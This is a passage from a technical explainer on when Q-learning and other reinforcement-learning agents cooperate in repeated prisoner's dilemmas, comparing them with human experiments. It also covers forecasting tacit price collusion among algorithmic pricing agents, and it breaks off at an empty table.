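The agents' strategies help explain the split. More exploration gives agents more chances to correct outdated estimates, which makes win-shift, lose-shift harder to sustain. Across the four games with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9, the share of win-shift, lose-shift eventually fell as exploration increased, and win-stay, lose-shift became the most common strategy. With R = 32, win-stay, lose-shift cannot be an equilibrium, and 92% of agents ended up always defecting when exploration faded slowly, even at δ = 0.95.

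When exploration faded at the original speed, however, longer memory reduced cooperation at R = 48 and δ = 0.95, from 60% with one round of memory to 49% with two and 46% with three. Agents with two rounds of memory can learn a slower form of win-shift, lose-shift, in which they cooperate only after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection. A pair using it cooperates in one round out of three. About 41% of these agents learned this form, and another 26% learned the original form. With three rounds of memory, some agents learned an even slower form that produces cooperation in one round out of four.

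The researchers tried 75 combinations of memory, exploration and learning rate for the Q-learning agents. In every combination, people cooperated more than the agents, by 20 to 50 percentage points on average across the twelve games, and they cooperated more in over three quarters of the games.

### Adapting a forecast based on people

Q-learning agents respond to each factor in the same direction as people. They usually cooperate more when R or δ is higher, and they are more likely to cooperate when the basin is smaller. But their cooperation rates and strategies differ from people's. A forecaster can therefore find which of the twelve games are closest to a new game in basin size, and use what the agents did in those games as the forecast.

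The earlier worked example, with T = 60, R = 45, P = 25, S = 15 and δ = 0.7, has a basin size of 0.24, and the forecast for experienced people was 62%. In the two nearest games, with basin sizes of 0.27 and 0.22, the agents cooperated in 0.35% and 9% of rounds, respectively. The forecast for Q-learning agents trained with the original settings should therefore be below 10%.

Raising δ to 0.9 reduces the basin size to 0.06 and raises the forecast for people to about 80%. The agents cooperated in 66% and 55% of rounds in the two nearest games, which suggests about 60% here. But the gain from defecting is three quarters of R − P, much closer to the ratio in the game with R = 40 (two thirds) than in the one with R = 48 (less than a tenth). Win-shift, lose-shift should therefore be uncommon, and the average would probably come from a mix of runs with nearly full cooperation and runs with nearly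 full defection.

This second forecast is also sensitive to exploration. With the slow fade, cooperation was 81% and 85% in the two nearest games but only 20% at R = 40 and δ = 0.9, where the basin size is 0.09. A small error in judging which games are similar could change the forecast from frequent cooperation to frequent defection.

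## Setting exploration, learning rate and batch size

The forecasts for Q-learning agents so far come from runs in which exploration faded and each agent settled on a strategy. A program that must adapt to changing conditions, such as a shop's pricing program, may need to keep exploring, so Meylahn and Schäfer hold the exploration and learning rates constant. Two such agents never settle permanently, because a run of unlucky exploratory moves can always push them from one pair of strategies to another. The relevant measure is then the share of time they spend cooperating, rather than the chance that they end up cooperating.

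Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, with a small enough learning rate, the agents keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is the best reply to some strategy. This happens because an agent's exploratory moves can, by chance, match any strategy for long enough that its partner learns the best reply to it. By their formula, the proof covers only learning rates below 0.0001 at the discount factors they tested, while their simulations use rates of 0.1 to 0.2. They also conjecture that the share of time the agents spend at each pair eventually stops depending on their starting values, but only simulations support this so far.

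### What constant exploration does to each strategy

An agent with exploration rate ε plays the opposite of its preferred move with probability ε/2, because half of its random moves match the preferred one anyway. At ε = 0.1, two agents that both prefer to cooperate therefore do so together in 0.95², or 90%, of rounds. How often they cooperate over a long run depends on how their strategy recovers from accidents:

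- Two agents using win-stay, lose-shift both cooperate in 82% of rounds.
- Two agents using the one-round-memory version of grim trigger both cooperate in only 2.5%. Their cooperation breaks down after about ten rounds, and it resumes only when both happen to explore in the same round, which takes about 400 rounds.
- Two agents that always defect both cooperate in 0.25%.

Grim trigger can also stop being an equilibrium when agents give the future a lot of weight. Geng and colleagues derive the exact conditions for a dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b. With b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, grim trigger is the best reply to itself only if γ lies between 0.29 and 0.93. Above 0.93, an agent does better by cooperating after mutual defection than by defecting forever. Cooperating usually loses it a point, but if its partner explores in the same round,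 a long stretch of cooperation follows.

Win-stay, lose-shift requires γ above 0.43 in the same game, with no upper limit on γ. Geng and colleagues also simulated pairs with b = 5, γ = 0.999 and an exploration rate that fell to 0.01. The agents always defected at first, then moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger was practically absent in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations.

### The closest comparison between two actions

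That leaves win-stay, lose-shift and always defect as the main rivals. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that a pair of strategies lasts until random fluctuations in the Q-values change which of the two actions has the higher value in some situation. This is most likely where the two values are closest, so they compare the smallest gap under each strategy.

In this example, R = 48, γ = 0.9 and ε is close to zero. If both agents always defect, then in every situation defecting is worth P − S = 13 points more than cooperating, because the partner will defect next round whatever the agent does now.

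If both agents use win-stay, lose-shift, the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting is smallest after a round in which their moves matched. An agent that cooperates then gives up T − R = 2 points now but avoids mutual defection in the next round, where it would lose R − P = 23 points, or 20.7 after discounting. Cooperating is therefore worth 18.7 points more than defecting. After a round in which the moves differed, defecting is worth 33.7 points more than cooperating. A gap of 18.7 takes a larger fluctuation to overturn than one of 13, so these agents should spend most of their time cooperating.

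The smallest gaps are equal when γ(R − P) − (T − R) = P − S. Solving for γ, and including exploration, Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperative strategies dominate when

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}

As ε approaches zero, this boundary becomes (T + P − R − S)/(R − P). The risk-dominance threshold for grim trigger has the same numerator, but its denominator is T − S. Since R − P is always smaller than T − S, the boundary is always higher than the threshold. With R = 48, the boundary is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.39.

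The limit matches the risk-dominance threshold for win-stay, lose-shift because risk dominance depends on differences in total payoff, which are the two gaps above, each multiplied by 1/(1 − γ²).

The next table gives the lowest γ at which win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, based on the value gaps in Meylahn and Schäfer's derivation. It also gives the lowest γ at which their boundary predicts that cooperative strategies dominate.

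| ε | R = 48: equilibrium | R = 48: dominant | R = 40: equilibrium | R = 40: dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.67 | Never |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.78 | Never |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.91 | Never |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.96 | Never | Never |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | Never | Never | Never |

Exploration raises both requirements, because a partner that sometimes moves at random rewards and punishes less reliably. With R = 48, no discount factor is high enough once ε exceeds about 0.165. With R = 40, the boundary is 1.53 even without exploration. For these values of T, P and S, the boundary falls below 1 only if R is above 44.

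### How well the boundary predicts

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, exploration rate and learning rate. For each combination, they ran ten pairs of agents from different starting values for 200 million rounds. They measured the time agents spent in five common strategy pairs and called the outcome cooperative if more than half of that time was in cooperative pairs. These five strategy pairs accounted for 77% to 90% of all rounds on average, depending on the exploration and learning rates.

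They scored the predictions with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a rule predicts both cooperative and uncooperative outcomes well. Predicting defection everywhere would score at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and shifting it in either direction lowered the score.

That result depends on what counts as cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer counted as cooperative a strategy pair they call anti-grim trigger, in which both agents cooperate after mutual defection and defect otherwise, so the agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When the researchers judged outcomes by the agents' moves instead, the boundary scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill at least half of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. Near the boundary, one agent cooperated while the other defected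 in many rounds. A γ above the boundary is therefore good evidence that mutual defection will not dominate, but much weaker evidence that mutual cooperation will.

The test also covered only exploration and learning rates between 0.1 and 0.2, and values of γ up to 0.85. Accuracy declined as γ rose. With both rates at 0.025, the score fell to 0.82, and the rule misclassified more than a third of the cases in one of the two classes.

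The runs by Kasberger and colleagues with at least 5% exploration are a check outside that range. At ε = 0.05, the boundary is 0.74 for R = 48, and no γ is high enough for R = 40 or 32. These results correctly predict the outcome in five of the seven games reported earlier. One of the two errors is the game with R = 48 and γ = 0.75, just above the boundary, where the agents cooperated in only 16% of rounds.

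The other error is more serious. With R = 40 and γ = 0.95, the boundary predicts that defection dominates, but the agents cooperated in 74% of rounds. This may be because the argument compares how large a fluctuation must be to dislodge each strategy but ignores how large the fluctuations actually are. Meylahn and Schäfer acknowledge that the size of the fluctuations also depends on the payoffs and grows as γ approaches 1. A forecaster should not use the boundary to rule out cooperation at discount factors of 0.9 or more.

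### When exploration is too rare

Lowering ε lowers the boundary, but it can also produce cooperation that does not depend on the future. Geng and colleagues analyse two identical agents without memory, for which always defecting is the only true equilibrium. But if ε is below 1 − √(c/b) and the agents start with optimistic enough values, they can stay near a point where cooperating and defecting have the same estimated value. With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit on ε is 0.29. At ε = 0.1, cooperating is the preferred action about 94% of the time.

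The agents switch back and forth much like those in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, because each updates the value of its preferred action often and the value of the other action rarely. More exploration evens out the two update rates, and the cooperation disappears. The condition does not contain γ. Researchers on algorithmic pricing have raised a similar concern about high prices that result from too little exploration.

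If agents cooperate at a low exploration rate ε, a developer can repeat the run with a higher one. If cooperation then collapses even though γ is still well above the boundary at the new ε, the earlier cooperation may have come from outdated estimates.

### Batch size and noise

An agent can play many rounds with a fixed strategy, then update its table using the average of what it observed. The number of rounds between updates is the batch size. Chance has less influence on each update as the batch grows, and with a very large batch the averages are nearly exact, so learning is almost deterministic. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) studied batch size in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and suggested that small batches describe people in experiments better than large ones.

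*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) adds the parts of the learning process one at a time to find out what this noise contributes. It uses a close relative of Q-learning called Expected SARSA, which values the next situation by averaging over the agent's own moves, including exploratory ones.

| Learning process | How often agents reached win-stay, lose-shift |
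|---|---|
| Exact information, with an immediate switch to the best reply | At most 1.6% of starting strategy pairs |
| Exact information, with gradual updates | At most 40–50% of starting values |
| Batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, with gradual updates | More than 80% of runs |

The gradual updates produced the middle figure only when the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. With noise, many runs first reached always defect or grim trigger and later left that strategy, while the share using win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift is the most stable of the three under noise. The later boundary is consistent with this, because their discount factor of 0.99 is above it at ε = 0.1 for both sets of payoffs they studied.

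In Geng and colleagues' theory, the typical size of the noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the noise. The rate at which agents switch between equilibria falls exponentially with the ratio of batch size to learning rate, so doubling the batch delays a switch about as much as halving the learning rate.

They derived the switching rates for a one-round stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect. The repeated dilemma has a similar structure once cooperation is an equilibrium, but they did not test batch size directly in it. In their stag hunt simulations, agents that started by defecting switched to cooperating sooner with smaller batches.

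Noise also helps agents leave cooperation, so smaller batches don't necessarily lead to more cooperation. The long-run share of cooperation depends on which equilibrium is harder to leave. When Barfuss and Meylahn varied the batch size between 1,000 and 10,000 rounds in the repeated dilemma, they found no consistent pattern. Batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds, with learning and exploration rates of 0.1 or 0.2, gave high cooperation quickly. Agents that updated after every round also learned to cooperate, but took about a million rounds instead of about 100,000.

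### Gradual updating and the choice of equilibrium

Even without noise, the size of each update can determine which equilibrium two agents reach. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep two tables. One table sets how an agent acts during a batch, and the other records what it learns. After each batch, the agent moves the acting table part of the way towards the learned values. Developers often use such gradual updates to make training more stable.

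The agents can see only whether both cooperated in the previous round, so they have four possible strategies. Mutual grim trigger and mutual defection are both equilibria over a range of discount factors. The payoffs, γ and ε determine that range, and the speed of updating does not affect it. With R = 40, for example, the lower end of the range rises from 0.40 to 0.46 as ε goes from zero to 0.1.

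Suppose one agent starts with always defect and the other with grim trigger. Each agent's best reply is to adopt the other's strategy, so the outcome depends on who switches first. If agents switch fully to the best reply after a batch, the two equilibria are equally likely. If they update gradually, the agent with the larger gain from switching usually changes first, because its values move faster.

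With R = 40, γ = 0.75 and little exploration, the defector gains 35 points by switching to grim trigger, and the other agent gains 13 by switching to always defect. These two gains also determined the basin size. For very gradual updates, the formula in Martucci and colleagues gives a probability of 1 − ½ × 13/35, or 81%, that both agents end up with grim trigger. With R = 32, the gains are 3 and 13 points, and the probability is ½ × 3/13, or 12%. From this starting point, gradual updating therefore favours grim trigger when it is risk-dominant and always defect when it is not.

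Agents that switch fully reach mutual grim trigger a quarter of the time, averaged over all starting points. For agents that update gradually, Martucci and colleagues prove only that the share is between 1/16 and 3/4. In one of their simulated settings, it rose to roughly 60%.

Reaching this equilibrium does not guarantee much cooperation. At ε = 0.1, two grim-trigger agents both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds, so the benefit appears mainly if the developer later turns exploration off. The analysis also assumes very large batches and leaves out the win-stay, lose-shift strategy, which the agents cannot represent.

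### Which settings move the threshold

Of these settings, only exploration changes the γ required for cooperation in the formulas above. Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary does not include the learning rate, and its predictions are about equally accurate at all three learning rates they tested.

| Setting | Effect on the γ required | Effect on the course of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher exploration rate | Raises it | Speeds up learning at first; at 0.3, Barfuss and Meylahn found little cooperation |
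| Higher learning rate | None in the boundary | Agents leave their starting strategies sooner |
| Larger batches | None | Less noise, so agents switch equilibria less often |
| More gradual updates between batches | None | Can favour either equilibrium, depending on the payoffs, γ and ε |

Learning rate, batch size and starting values affect only the timing if training lasts long enough for the agents to lose all trace of their starting values. That can take a very long time. In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, the exploration rate needed to reach that point within 200 million rounds was roughly proportional to γ divided by the learning rate. In a shorter run, or one with very large batches, the agents may stay at the first equilibrium they reach. These three settings can then determine the result, even though they do not change the threshold.

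In the worked example with T = 60, R = 45, P = 25 and S = 15, the boundary is 25/20 = 1.25 without exploration and higher with it. Agents that keep exploring should therefore mostly defect at γ = 0.7, which agrees with the earlier forecast of less than 10% cooperation when exploration fades. At γ = 0.9, the boundary still predicts defection, while the forecast with fading exploration was about 60% cooperation. Because the boundary failed at R = 40 and γ = 0.95, the outcome at γ = 0.9 is too uncertain to settle by formula, and a developer would have to train several pairs of agents at the intended exploration rate.

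## Choosing who meets whom in training

Most of the training runs described so far kept the same two agents together. If an agent meets a new partner every round, γ still gives the next round the same weight, but the agent it exploited is no longer there to retaliate. With R = 40, an agent that defects on a cooperator then gains 10 points and loses nothing, even at γ = 0.95. A long future supports cooperation among changing partners only if punishment can spread through the group or partners can see each other's records.

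### People who change partners every round

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh, using T = 30, R = 20, P = 10, S = 0 and δ = 0.9. In some sessions, 14 students played each supergame in fixed pairs. In others, the computer drew new pairs after every round, and nobody knew whom they were facing.

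In the first round, the students cooperated at similar rates, 48% in fixed pairs and 43% in changing ones. Over whole sessions, the rates were 55% and 7.5%, and the gap grew with practice. When the researchers switched some groups from fixed to changing pairs partway through a session, cooperation collapsed at once. It rose just as quickly in groups switched the other way, so habit cannot explain the difference.

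In theory, the students in changing pairs could have cooperated too. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that anonymous strangers can sustain cooperation if everyone who experiences a defection defects from then on. One defection then spreads through the group and eventually reaches the player who started it. Duffy and Ochs calculated that the payoffs in their experiment made this strategy an equilibrium in groups of up to 30, but groups of six cooperated no more than groups of 14.

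Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found far more cooperation among strangers. Students at Purdue University played in groups of four, with T = 30, R = 25, P = 10, S = 5 and δ = 0.95. If one of the four defects, the defector and the victim have a one-in-three chance of meeting each other in the next round. Otherwise each of them defects on one of the two remaining cooperators, and from the following round all four defect. Because defection takes time to spread, the lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium rises from 0.25 in a fixed pair to 0.44, still far below the 0.95 used in the experiment.

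| What the students could see or do | Group size | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| See only their own partner's move | 4 | 59.5% |
| See every move in the group, without names | 4 | 58.6% |
| See every move in the group, with an identity number for each player | 4 | 81.5% |
| See only their own partner's move, then pay 5 points to take 10 from that partner | 4 | 74.2% |
| See only their own partner's move | 14 | 23.6% |

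When everyone sees every move, the whole group can start punishing immediately, which lowers the threshold back to 0.25. But cooperation rose only when the students could also tell who had made each move. They then mostly punished the people who had defected against them and paid little attention to how those people had treated others.

Such personal retaliation is a weaker threat, because a defector meets the victim in only one round out of three. In a randomly paired group of N players who recognise each other, defecting gains T − R now and loses R − P in one of every N − 1 later rounds, on average. The equilibrium threshold becomes

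δ ≥ (N − 1)(T − R)/[(N − 1)(T − R) + (R − P)]

For Camera and Casari's groups of four, this gives a threshold of 0.5. For the game with T = 50, R = 40 and P = 25, the threshold rises from 0.40 in a fixed pair to 0.67 in a group of four and 0.86 in a group of ten.

Being able to pay to fine a partner lets the victim retaliate before the pair splits up. In theory, this option should change nothing, since a player who cares only about points never gains by paying. But cooperators who met a defector paid to fine them 58% of the time. A program that learns only from its own reward has no reason to pay, so this result is a poor guide to how such agents would behave.

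Camera and Casari suggest that their students cooperated more than Duffy and Ochs's because they had more generous payoffs, a higher δ and smaller groups. Group size clearly mattered in Camera and Casari's experiment. Their groups of 14 still cooperated three times as often as Duffy and Ochs's strangers in Pittsburgh, but the groups of 14 played only one supergame, and the Pittsburgh students cooperated less as they gained experience.

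### Q-learning agents that change partners

Kasberger and colleagues had their agents change partners less often. Each agent stayed with one partner for a whole supergame of random length, then moved to another partner within a group of ten, as the people in their laboratory sessions did. An agent that defected could therefore still face retaliation from the same partner, and the threshold formulas still applied.

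Even so, the agents cooperated in less than 10% of rounds unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Agents in fixed pairs had cooperated in 66% of rounds with R = 48 and δ = 0.9. When the researchers split play into many supergames but kept the same two agents together, cooperation stayed close to its original level, so the splitting did not cause the drop.

Agents also no longer learned win-shift, lose-shift and rarely learned win-stay, lose-shift. Most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. This makes sense if an agent needs one strategy for nine different partners, some of whom defect. A partner that always defects can exploit grim trigger only once but can exploit win-stay, lose-shift repeatedly. The coincidence of timing that produces win-shift, lose-shift is also harder to repeat with nine partners.

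Training also took longer in the larger groups, because all ten agents had to settle on a strategy before it could stop. Kasberger and colleagues caution that the longer training may explain part of the difference and leave that question to future work.

### Reputation

If an agent's record is visible, its next partner can punish it for how it treated the previous one. Geng and colleagues model this in their dilemma with cost c and benefit b. Each agent has a label, which is good if it cooperated in its latest round and bad if it defected. A new partner sees the label with probability q and otherwise treats the agent as good. The partner cooperates with good agents and defects against bad ones.

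Defecting saves an agent c now. In the next round, its partner sees the bad label with probability q and withholds b. The agent can restore its label by cooperating in that round, so only one round's benefit is at stake. Cooperating with a good partner is therefore the better choice when γqb > c, which is the reputation condition mentioned earlier:

γq > c/b

The payoffs in Duffy and Ochs fit this model, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 10 points and raises the other player's by 20. Suppose agents play that game with γ = 0.9 and see a partner's label half the time. Defecting gains an agent 10 points now and loses it an expected 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9 points later, so defecting is better. If agents see the label 60% of the time, the expected loss rises to 10.8 points, and cooperating is better. Cooperating becomes the better choice when q rises above about 0.56.

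People cooperated much less than this condition would suggest. In one version of their experiment, Duffy and Ochs always showed students what their new partner had done in the previous round (q = 1). If partners punished a bad record, defecting would have an expected loss of 18 points. Cooperation averaged less than 20% in both halves of the sessions, not significantly more than when students saw no record. The formula assumes that partners act on the record, but the students at Purdue mostly reacted to how a partner had treated them personally.

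Agents did learn to cooperate in a simulation by Geng and colleagues. It had 100 agents, with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, so γq was about 0.9, well above the required 0.2. The agents began by defecting and learned to cooperate with good partners. However, the researchers had programmed them always to defect on bad partners, so they only had to learn how to treat good ones.

That restriction matters because an agent facing a bad partner can also protect its own label by cooperating, at the same cost c and for the same expected gain γqb. So whenever reputation makes it worthwhile to cooperate with good partners, agents free to choose would cooperate with bad ones too. No agent would then punish defection, and the reason to cooperate would disappear.

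A labelling rule can avoid this by treating a good agent's defection on a bad partner as justified, so that the punisher keeps its good label. Geng and colleagues examine eight rules, known as the "leading eight", that combine strategies with this kind of labelling. They find that all eight can sustain cooperation when γ > c/b, provided agents almost always see the labels. In simulations that started from defection, agents reached each of the eight strategies.

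### Self-play, earlier versions and varied partners

In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself or another agent learning in the same way. Because both can change together, they may reach cooperation that neither could start alone. They may also settle on defection and never meet a partner that would reward cooperation.

Developers can also store earlier versions of an agent and use them as its partners, as some do when training language models. A stored version can retaliate within a game but has stopped learning, so the agent's choices cannot affect how that version plays in later games. The behavior that training rewards then depends on which versions are stored.

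Suppose R = 40 and δ = 0.75, and one fifth of the stored versions use grim trigger while the rest always defect. A new agent averages 101.6 points a game by playing grim trigger and 105 by always defecting. If two fifths use grim trigger, the averages are 116.2 and 110, so cooperating is better. Grim trigger becomes the better choice when the share of stored versions using it passes the basin size of 0.27. In this calculation, a store filled mainly early in training, when most agents defect, would keep rewarding defection.

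A third option is to mix learning agents with fixed programs that use many strategies. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, did this with small recurrent neural networks, which keep a running memory of the game. Each game lasted 100 rounds, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The agents played half their games against another learner and half against a program with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

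The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, under both of the training methods that the researchers tried. They then repeated the training with one feature changed at a time:

- Without the random programs, the learners ended in mutual defection.
- With the programs still present, but with information at the start of each game about which program the agent faced or that it faced another learner, the learners also ended in mutual defection.

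The shadow of the future does not explain these differences. One training method used γ = 0.99, which gives a basin size of about 0.01 for these payoffs, but its agents still defected when trained without the random programs.

The test with labelled partners is more informative than the test without random programs. The agents still met a wide variety of partners, but they no longer had to work out how each one played. They could also learn a separate way of playing against other learners, which amounts to self-play again. The test without random programs is harder to interpret because the researchers also had to replace the initial training data for one of the two methods.

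Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation through in-context inference, meaning that an agent works out its partner's strategy during a game and adapts without any change to its network's weights. They tested the explanation in three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to recognise how a partner was playing and to switch to the best reply within a game.
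2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, a way of playing that gets an adaptable partner to cooperate while leaving it the smaller share of the rewards.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate, and both moved towards mutual cooperation.

The last step was less reliable with the more standard of the two training methods. Agents trained with that method moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

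Varied partners were associated with more cooperation in this experiment but less among the Q-learning agents in groups of ten. Memory may explain the difference, since those Q-learning agents remembered only one round and could not track a partner's behavior over a whole game. The two experiments also differed in payoffs, learning methods and kinds of partner, so longer memory alone might not reverse the effect.

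### What each arrangement favours

| Who meets whom | What it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same partner throughout | Cooperation where payoffs and δ are favourable, including cycles that need no retaliation | Q-learning experiments |
| A new partner each supergame | Defection in most games, and grim trigger where cooperation survives | Q-learning experiments by Kasberger and colleagues |
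| A new partner each round, with no records | Defection, especially in large groups | Experiments with people |
| A new partner each round, with visible records | Cooperation if γq > c/b and partners act on the records | Theory and simulations by Geng and colleagues; weak support from people |
| Stored earlier versions | Whichever strategy does best against the versions in the store | Calculation above |
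| Learners mixed with varied programs, without labels | Cooperation between learners that can adapt during a game | Neural-network experiments by Weis and colleagues |

Where cooperation is wanted, changing agents' partners does less harm if the effects of their actions persist in the environment. Geng and colleagues study a game in which any defection degrades a shared environment and mutual cooperation restores it. In their simulation, a cooperator gives up 1 point, and the other player receives 5 in the good state but only 2 in the degraded one. A defector keeps the 1 point but receives 3 fewer in the next round, so agents can sustain cooperation if the discount factor γ is above one third, even if they know nothing about each other. By the same reasoning, a fishing crew that stays on one lake has a reason to spare the stock even if the other crew there keeps changing.

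Changing a pricing agent's rivals during training can help prevent collusion when high prices depend on retaliation and a new rival cannot find out how the agent behaved before. Public price histories can weaken this protection by giving the agent a reputation. The protection may also fade if the agent keeps learning after deployment, since it may then face the same rival every day.

Rotation does not guarantee competition even under good conditions. At δ = 0.95 and R of at least 40, some Q-learning agents still cooperated in groups of ten, mostly through grim trigger, which punishes a rival for deviating. Kasberger and colleagues also warn that a game with two moves may leave out much of what happens in a real market, where firms can choose among many prices. A developer who relies on rotation should therefore test the trained agents against a fixed rival before using them.

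## Forecasting collusion among pricing agents

A pricing agent can usually choose among many prices, so it can undercut a rival slightly or heavily, and two agents can collude at several price levels. The formulas for the repeated dilemma still apply, but each price at which the agents might collude has its own threshold.

### A threshold for each price

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* illustrates the difference with a small market. Two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. The cheaper shop serves every customer, and if the prices are equal, the shops split the customers equally. Total sales are 3 minus the lower price.

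Suppose the shops can charge only 0.5 or 2. Each earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.25, R = 1, P = 0.625 and S = 0, so the equilibrium threshold is 0.40 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.70.

If the shops can also charge 1 or 1.5, a shop can undercut a price of 2 by charging 1.5 instead of dropping to 0.5. It then earns 2.25, which makes a price of 2 much harder to sustain. The table assumes that both shops charge 0.5 forever after any undercutting.

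| Price both shops charge | Profit for each | Best price for undercutting | Profit from undercutting | Equilibrium threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 1 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.77 |

With γ = 0.5, the threat of retaliation could sustain a price of 1 but not 1.5, the price that earns the shops the most. If trained agents charged 1.5 anyway, a forecaster should look for a cause other than the shadow of the future.

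The basin size is harder to apply to pricing agents because, with many possible prices, its value depends on which two strategies the forecaster compares. Forecasts for these agents therefore rely more on simulations.

### Q-learning agents with fifteen prices

The simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) started most of the current debate. Two firms sold similar but not identical products, so a firm that charged more than its rival lost some but not all of its customers. Each firm's Q-learning agent chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. Each agent remembered both firms' last prices, so its table had 3,375 entries, compared with eight in the dilemma. The agents explored less over time.

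The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

Here π is a firm's average profit after training, π_N is its profit in the one-round equilibrium, and π_M is its profit if the two firms priced like a monopoly. Competition gives a value of 0, and perfect collusion gives a value of 1.

The experiments covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 pairs of agents for each. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% in every combination, and 85% in the one examined most closely. Both agents were playing a best reply to the other in about half of those runs, and on average an agent lost only 0.2% by not playing its best reply.

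To find out why the agents did not undercut each other, the researchers took trained pairs and forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced that agent's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, and the average loss was 3–4%.

The best evidence that this was punishment comes from small price cuts. After a small cut, both agents lowered their prices further before recovering. If they had only been drifting back to their usual prices, prices should have started rising at once. The agent that made the cut also lowered its price again while its rival's last price was still high, which makes sense if it had learned to expect retaliation.

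The agents learned to return to high prices. None of them used grim trigger, which works as badly with exploration here as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

Collusion also survived several changes to the market:

- The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Slower-fading exploration raised the figure for three firms to nearly 75%.
- When random shocks to demand were large, the gain was still 70%.
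- When a second or third firm entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60%. Punishments became milder, and price cuts paid off in a sizeable fraction of cases.

### How the discount factor affects prices

The theory predicts that agents with a low γ should compete. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell smoothly as they lowered γ, from over 80% to 16% at γ = 0.35. The 16% figure overstates the collusion, because none of the 15 available prices exactly matched the competitive price, and rounding up to the next available price would alone give a gain of about 12%.

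The fall began well before γ reached 0.40, the approximate threshold for sustaining the monopoly price with grim trigger. Forecasters should therefore not expect a sudden change at that threshold.

The relationship reverses at both ends of the range. The profit gain rose slightly as γ fell below 0.35, and it declined as γ came very close to 1. The researchers attribute the first reversal to the speed of learning. A new payoff's weight relative to an established estimate is about α(1 − γ). With α = 0.15, this is 0.0075 at γ = 0.95 but 0.0975 at γ = 0.35, thirteen times as much. Agents with a low γ therefore more quickly overwrite what they have learned, which can prevent them from finding the best reply. Near γ = 1, new payoffs barely change the estimates.

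Changing γ thus changes two things. A developer who wants to isolate the effect of the weight given to future rewards could adjust α to keep α(1 − γ) constant, although α cannot exceed 1.

### Firms that take turns

Competing firms rarely change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, let two Q-learning agents set prices in turn, each responding to its rival's current price. In the main simulations, the agents chose from seven prices and γ was 0.95. An agent could tell from its rival's current price whether it had been undercut, so it did not need to remember earlier prices and its table had only 49 entries.

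Of 1,000 runs, 667 ended in a collusive equilibrium, 241 of them at the monopoly price. When Klein forced one agent to cut its price in those 241 runs, the agent lost more in the resulting price war than it had gained from the cut. After a few periods, the agents jumped back to the monopoly price.

With 25 possible prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Prices fell in small steps until one agent raised its price sharply, and then the undercutting began again. The same agent always made the costly jump, while the other profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. Simulations with few prices may therefore predict high prices but not the pattern they will follow.

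Lower discount factors again led to competition, and profits rose with γ until learning failed close to 1.

Similar cycles occur in petrol markets. Klein cites a 2020 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, in which margins rose by an average of 28% where two competing stations both adopted pricing algorithms. The increase was gradual, which suggests learning. But the study treated the algorithms as black boxes, so it cannot establish whether retaliation caused the increase.

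### High prices without any future

Agents can also reach high prices when they give no weight to the future and remember nothing about past prices. In the earlier example of two shops that can charge 0.5 or 2, an agent with γ = 0 and no memory keeps just two estimates, one for each price. With α = 0.15, it moves an estimate 15% of the way towards each new profit. In one possible run, both agents start out valuing the high price at 1 and the low price at 0.9. In round 1, shop A tries the low price at random.

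| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimates for 2 and 0.5 | B's estimates for 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
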